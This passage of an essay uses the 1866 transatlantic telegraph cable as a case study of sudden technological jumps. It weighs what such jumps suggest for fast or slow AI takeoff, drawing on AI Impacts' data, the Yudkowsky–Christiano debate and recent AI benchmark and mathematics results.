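A comparison of one year with the next could also reflect the recovery from the American Civil War, which had ended in April 1865. Steinwender adjusted for cotton supplies and transport costs, and the results hardly changed. She also used differences in delay caused by weather, which made some steamships late, and by occasional cable breakdowns. Each extra day of delay was associated with a rise of about 23% in the variance of the price gap. When she separated this effect from the overall change between the two years, the estimate fell to 15% and became much less certain.

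The strongest evidence is that New York traders began reacting to newer Liverpool prices once the cable opened. Before the cable, prices in New York followed the ten-day-old Liverpool price that had come by ship. They showed no response to the previous day's price, which nobody in New York could have known. After the cable opened, they followed the telegraphed price and no longer responded to the older one.

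Studies of financial markets offer similar evidence. Hoag (2006), in *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows*, tracked the daily price of one security traded in both New York and London, and found some evidence that the lag between the two markets fell from ten days to zero. According to Herger, Garbade and Silber (1978) found that returns on US government bonds in the two cities converged after 1866. Herger also cites Hoag's warning that this convergence could be spurious, because the Civil War had just ended and a London banking crisis that began in May 1866 was easing.

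Herger's study of the 1851 Channel cable found a much smaller effect. Returns on currency trades in London and Paris were already closely aligned before the cable opened, so speculators had apparently been guessing the other city's exchange rate quite well. But news had taken only about a day to travel between the two cities before the cable, and weekly data may be too coarse to show much change.

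Prices on the two sides of the Atlantic responded to the telegraph almost at once, but new ways of doing business took longer. Transatlantic trading in cotton futures, which are contracts to buy or sell cotton at a later date, began only in 1868 or 1869 and became common in the 1870s. The 1858 cable had no comparable effect on trade, although AI Impacts measures its jump in message speed as larger than the later cable's. It never opened to the public, and Steinwender considers it too slow for commercial use.

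## What the case says about a fast or slow AI takeoff

AI may have thresholds like the one the cable crossed, where years of steady progress produce a large practical gain all at once. How likely this is depends partly on how often technologies progress this suddenly.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised 2020) covers 38 trends. Twelve of them had at least one large robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps.

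A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year, or roughly 1% per decade. But such jumps made up 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The yearly rate helps estimate whether AI will jump next year. The 14% figure is probably more useful for thinking about takeoff, because the question there is how AI will get from one level of ability to another, whenever that happens. The yearly rate may also be too low for AI, which now changes a great deal in a year, because some of the trends include centuries in which little changed.

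Both figures are loose upper bounds because of how the researchers chose the trends. Atlantic crossings also have a large influence, accounting for three of the 38 trends but four of the ten events: the two cables, the first nonstop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Without those three trends, the share with a large robust jump falls from 32% to 26%. AI Impacts' base rate also already includes the telegraph, so adding the telegraph as separate evidence would count it twice.

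In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps, and reading briefly about each. He thought 19 had jumped and another 13 might have, and he called 12 of these jumps big (24% of the sample). He then guessed that a third of the big ones, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

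That guess holds up fairly well. Sempere thought a big jump plausible for 12 of the 50 technologies. A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that the project had studied seven of those 12 and found large robust jumps in three. If the same ratio holds for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would show such jumps. But Sempere chose the 12 by his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

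Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, might be a jump. Others replied that GPT-3 had followed a known trend in which larger models perform better. Sempere's figures also cover a jump at any point in a technology's history, so the chance of one just as AI reaches human level must be lower.

AI Impacts became less sceptical of jumps over time. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) described the base rate of jumps as extremely low, when the project had verified about five examples. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Two years later Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had assumed that good cases were hard to find because few existed. Then people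 suggested better cases, and the researchers found others without looking for them, so she decided that they had been searching badly.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Atlantic cables also kept improving quickly after 1866. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Egyptians' sudden run of pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Grace thought the pattern needed checking before anyone relied on it. If it is real, a jump in AI would be a warning of more fast progress to come.

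### Whether ships and bridges are evidence about AI

Christiano expects gradual progress because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. If it is nearly as useful and many people are competing, someone will build it first. He therefore expects weaker AI systems to have already changed the economy a lot by the time AI can transform it. He expects exceptions in small fields and in qualities that nobody is trying hard to improve.

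AI Impacts' data broadly support him. The researchers call a metric a product feature if, like the size of a ship, it is desirable but far from the whole point of the product. Grace reports that these 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a large jump. The two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no large jumps either, although the image data covered only a few years.

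The telegraph is an exception mostly consistent with Christiano's argument. Customers paid for speed, so nobody was neglecting it. But only one company was trying to lay a cable across the Atlantic, and a cable that stopped nine-tenths of the way would have been useless.

Yudkowsky thinks AI could also be an exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates one of his arguments with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. A historian could later draw a smooth curve through its progress, but the curve would have been little help to people at the time, who didn't know which point on it mattered.

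Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to large changes in the world, such as spaceships and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI companies are constantly looking for such changes. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes a difference, but doubts that it guarantees a series of useful, partly general systems before fully general ones. Christiano's argument seems stronger, since AI companies are paid for the abilities that evolution did not select for in chimpanzees.

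In 2021 Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether the history of technology was relevant at all. There may or may not be an algorithm, unlike current ones, that could do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Bensinger treated this as a fact about the physical world, and saw no reason why a universe with such an algorithm should also have more sudden changes in ship sizes or bridge lengths. He compared the problem to guessing in 1800 how powerful a bomb based on unknown physics would be, where he thought even some very uncertain physics would help more than the history of steam engines and telescopes.

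Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, answered that AI Impacts was asking how often one clever idea greatly improves something many people are already working hard to improve, and that nobody was assuming bridges resemble AI. The researcher Carl Shulman added that past discoveries, including those in computer science, have mostly come in pieces small enough to average out when thousands of people contribute. He thought it would be a large extra coincidence if one algorithm produced a huge leap just as AI was starting to speed up its own development.

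Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used history as a starting point that details could override. New physics, for example, would have been a good reason to expect something unusual from nuclear weapons. For AI he started at about 5% and knew of no comparable reason to move far from it. Bensinger thought general intelligence was such a reason, because it had already transformed the world once, when humans acquired it.

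Much of this disagreement is about whether human-level AI needs an idea different in kind from current methods. Records of ships and bridges suggest that such ideas are rare in busy fields, which is a reason to ask for specific evidence before predicting one, but they can't settle whether AI needs one. The Atlantic cable isn't an example of such an idea, because the telegraph had been invented years earlier.

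Christiano did offer a test of his view, saying he would be surprised if a clever idea improved AI more than spending four times as much on computing would. He then looked at the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer seemed to have cut the computing needed for a given quality of translation by a factor of about 100 for English to German and about 10 for English to French. He counted this as evidence against his view, though he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew.

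### Automating AI research

The most discussed possible threshold in AI is the point at which AI can do AI research. Better AI would then produce still better AI, and progress might no longer depend on the number or speed of human researchers.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations. If each releases 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. A small difference around the threshold of one therefore decides whether the reaction dies out or grows. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, and that the mediocre version will already speed up progress. Astral Codex Ten also doubts the comparison, because nothing in AI corresponds to the neutrons that a reactor loses. Any system that can keep improving itself is in some sense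 above the threshold, and the question is how fast it improves.

Simple arithmetic partly supports both of them. Suppose AI takes over part of the research and does that part instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. So the speed rises smoothly, as Christiano expects, but most of the increase comes at the end. Whether anyone has time to react depends on how long AI takes to take over the last few per cent of the work.

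A half-built cable carried no messages, but AI that can do only part of a researcher's job is already useful. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. This is evidence against the idea that AI will contribute nothing to research until it can do all of it. It is weaker evidence about the last stage of automating research, because the hardest parts may also be the hardest to test.

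A takeoff driven by a feedback loop could be very fast without containing a jump. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but that it could look much like one to the people living through it. In 2018 the project doubted that this would happen, because feedback loops are common and very few grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled a continuous takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

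The transatlantic telegraph is a poor model for an AI takeoff. The cable made messages much faster, but faster messages did little to help anyone build the next cable. With AI research, the worry is that each advance will help produce the next one sooner.

### Measuring AI progress in years

AI Impacts' method can also be applied to current AI. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174 on this index, up from 169. In September, Epoch had estimated that the record was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gain equals about four months of progress, and less after subtracting the time since the last record. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a score over 300.

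Competitors also caught up quickly, as Christiano would predict. Within about a week of the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached as much as 27 hours. If a new model improved on that by a factor of 32, the same factor by which the 1858 cable beat the fastest steamship, it could do tasks that take a person about five months of full-time work. This would astonish people in the field, but a factor of 32 is only five doublings, so by AI Impacts' method it would equal 18 months of progress. At the exponential rate of the steamship records, the same improvement equaled 205 years of progress.

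On METR's trend, a ten-year discontinuity would require 33 doublings at once, or a ten-billion-fold improvement. The resulting model could do tasks that take a person more than thirty million years. No plausible advance in AI would meet the ten-year threshold, however abrupt it was.

Measuring a jump by the years it would have taken at the old rate therefore understates jumps in fast-moving fields and exaggerates them where almost nothing had been happening, as with Columbus. This may also help explain why Grace found no obvious rise in the rate of jumps since 1800, even though technology was advancing faster. For takeoff, the size of the jump and the time people have to respond seem more relevant than the number of years it would have taken before.

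In mathematics, the old rate of progress was slow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. If we treat the 32 results as one step, more than 34 years of progress came in half a year, a discontinuity of over 33 years. The size depends on the baseline, as it did for the cables. At the rate of the best earlier year, which had four results, the jump would be only seven and a half years.

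Whether this was one step is also debatable. None of the 32 results would be a jump if counted separately, and the episode would look like a change to a much faster rate. But many AI results did arrive together. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one day in October when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 63% of them full solutions. One model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems to try. The results covered most areas of mathematics, and only 21% were counterexamples, so a single trick is unlikely to explain them.

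The burst looks like a threshold effect. A model that is almost good enough to solve an open problem adds nothing to the count of solved ones, so models can improve for years before the count rises. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The wave of solved research problems came about a year later.

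One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, had come up in the 2021 debate. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of this conjecture about prime numbers would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI had greatly accelerated the economy. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at about one in three. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, when the world economy was growing far more slowly than 7% a year.

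This favours Yudkowsky only slightly. A person worked with the models, so the proof may not count as automated. Yudkowsky had also put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at only 40 to 65%, depending on how soon powerful AI arrived. Even if the proof counts, those figures make it at most about twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's.
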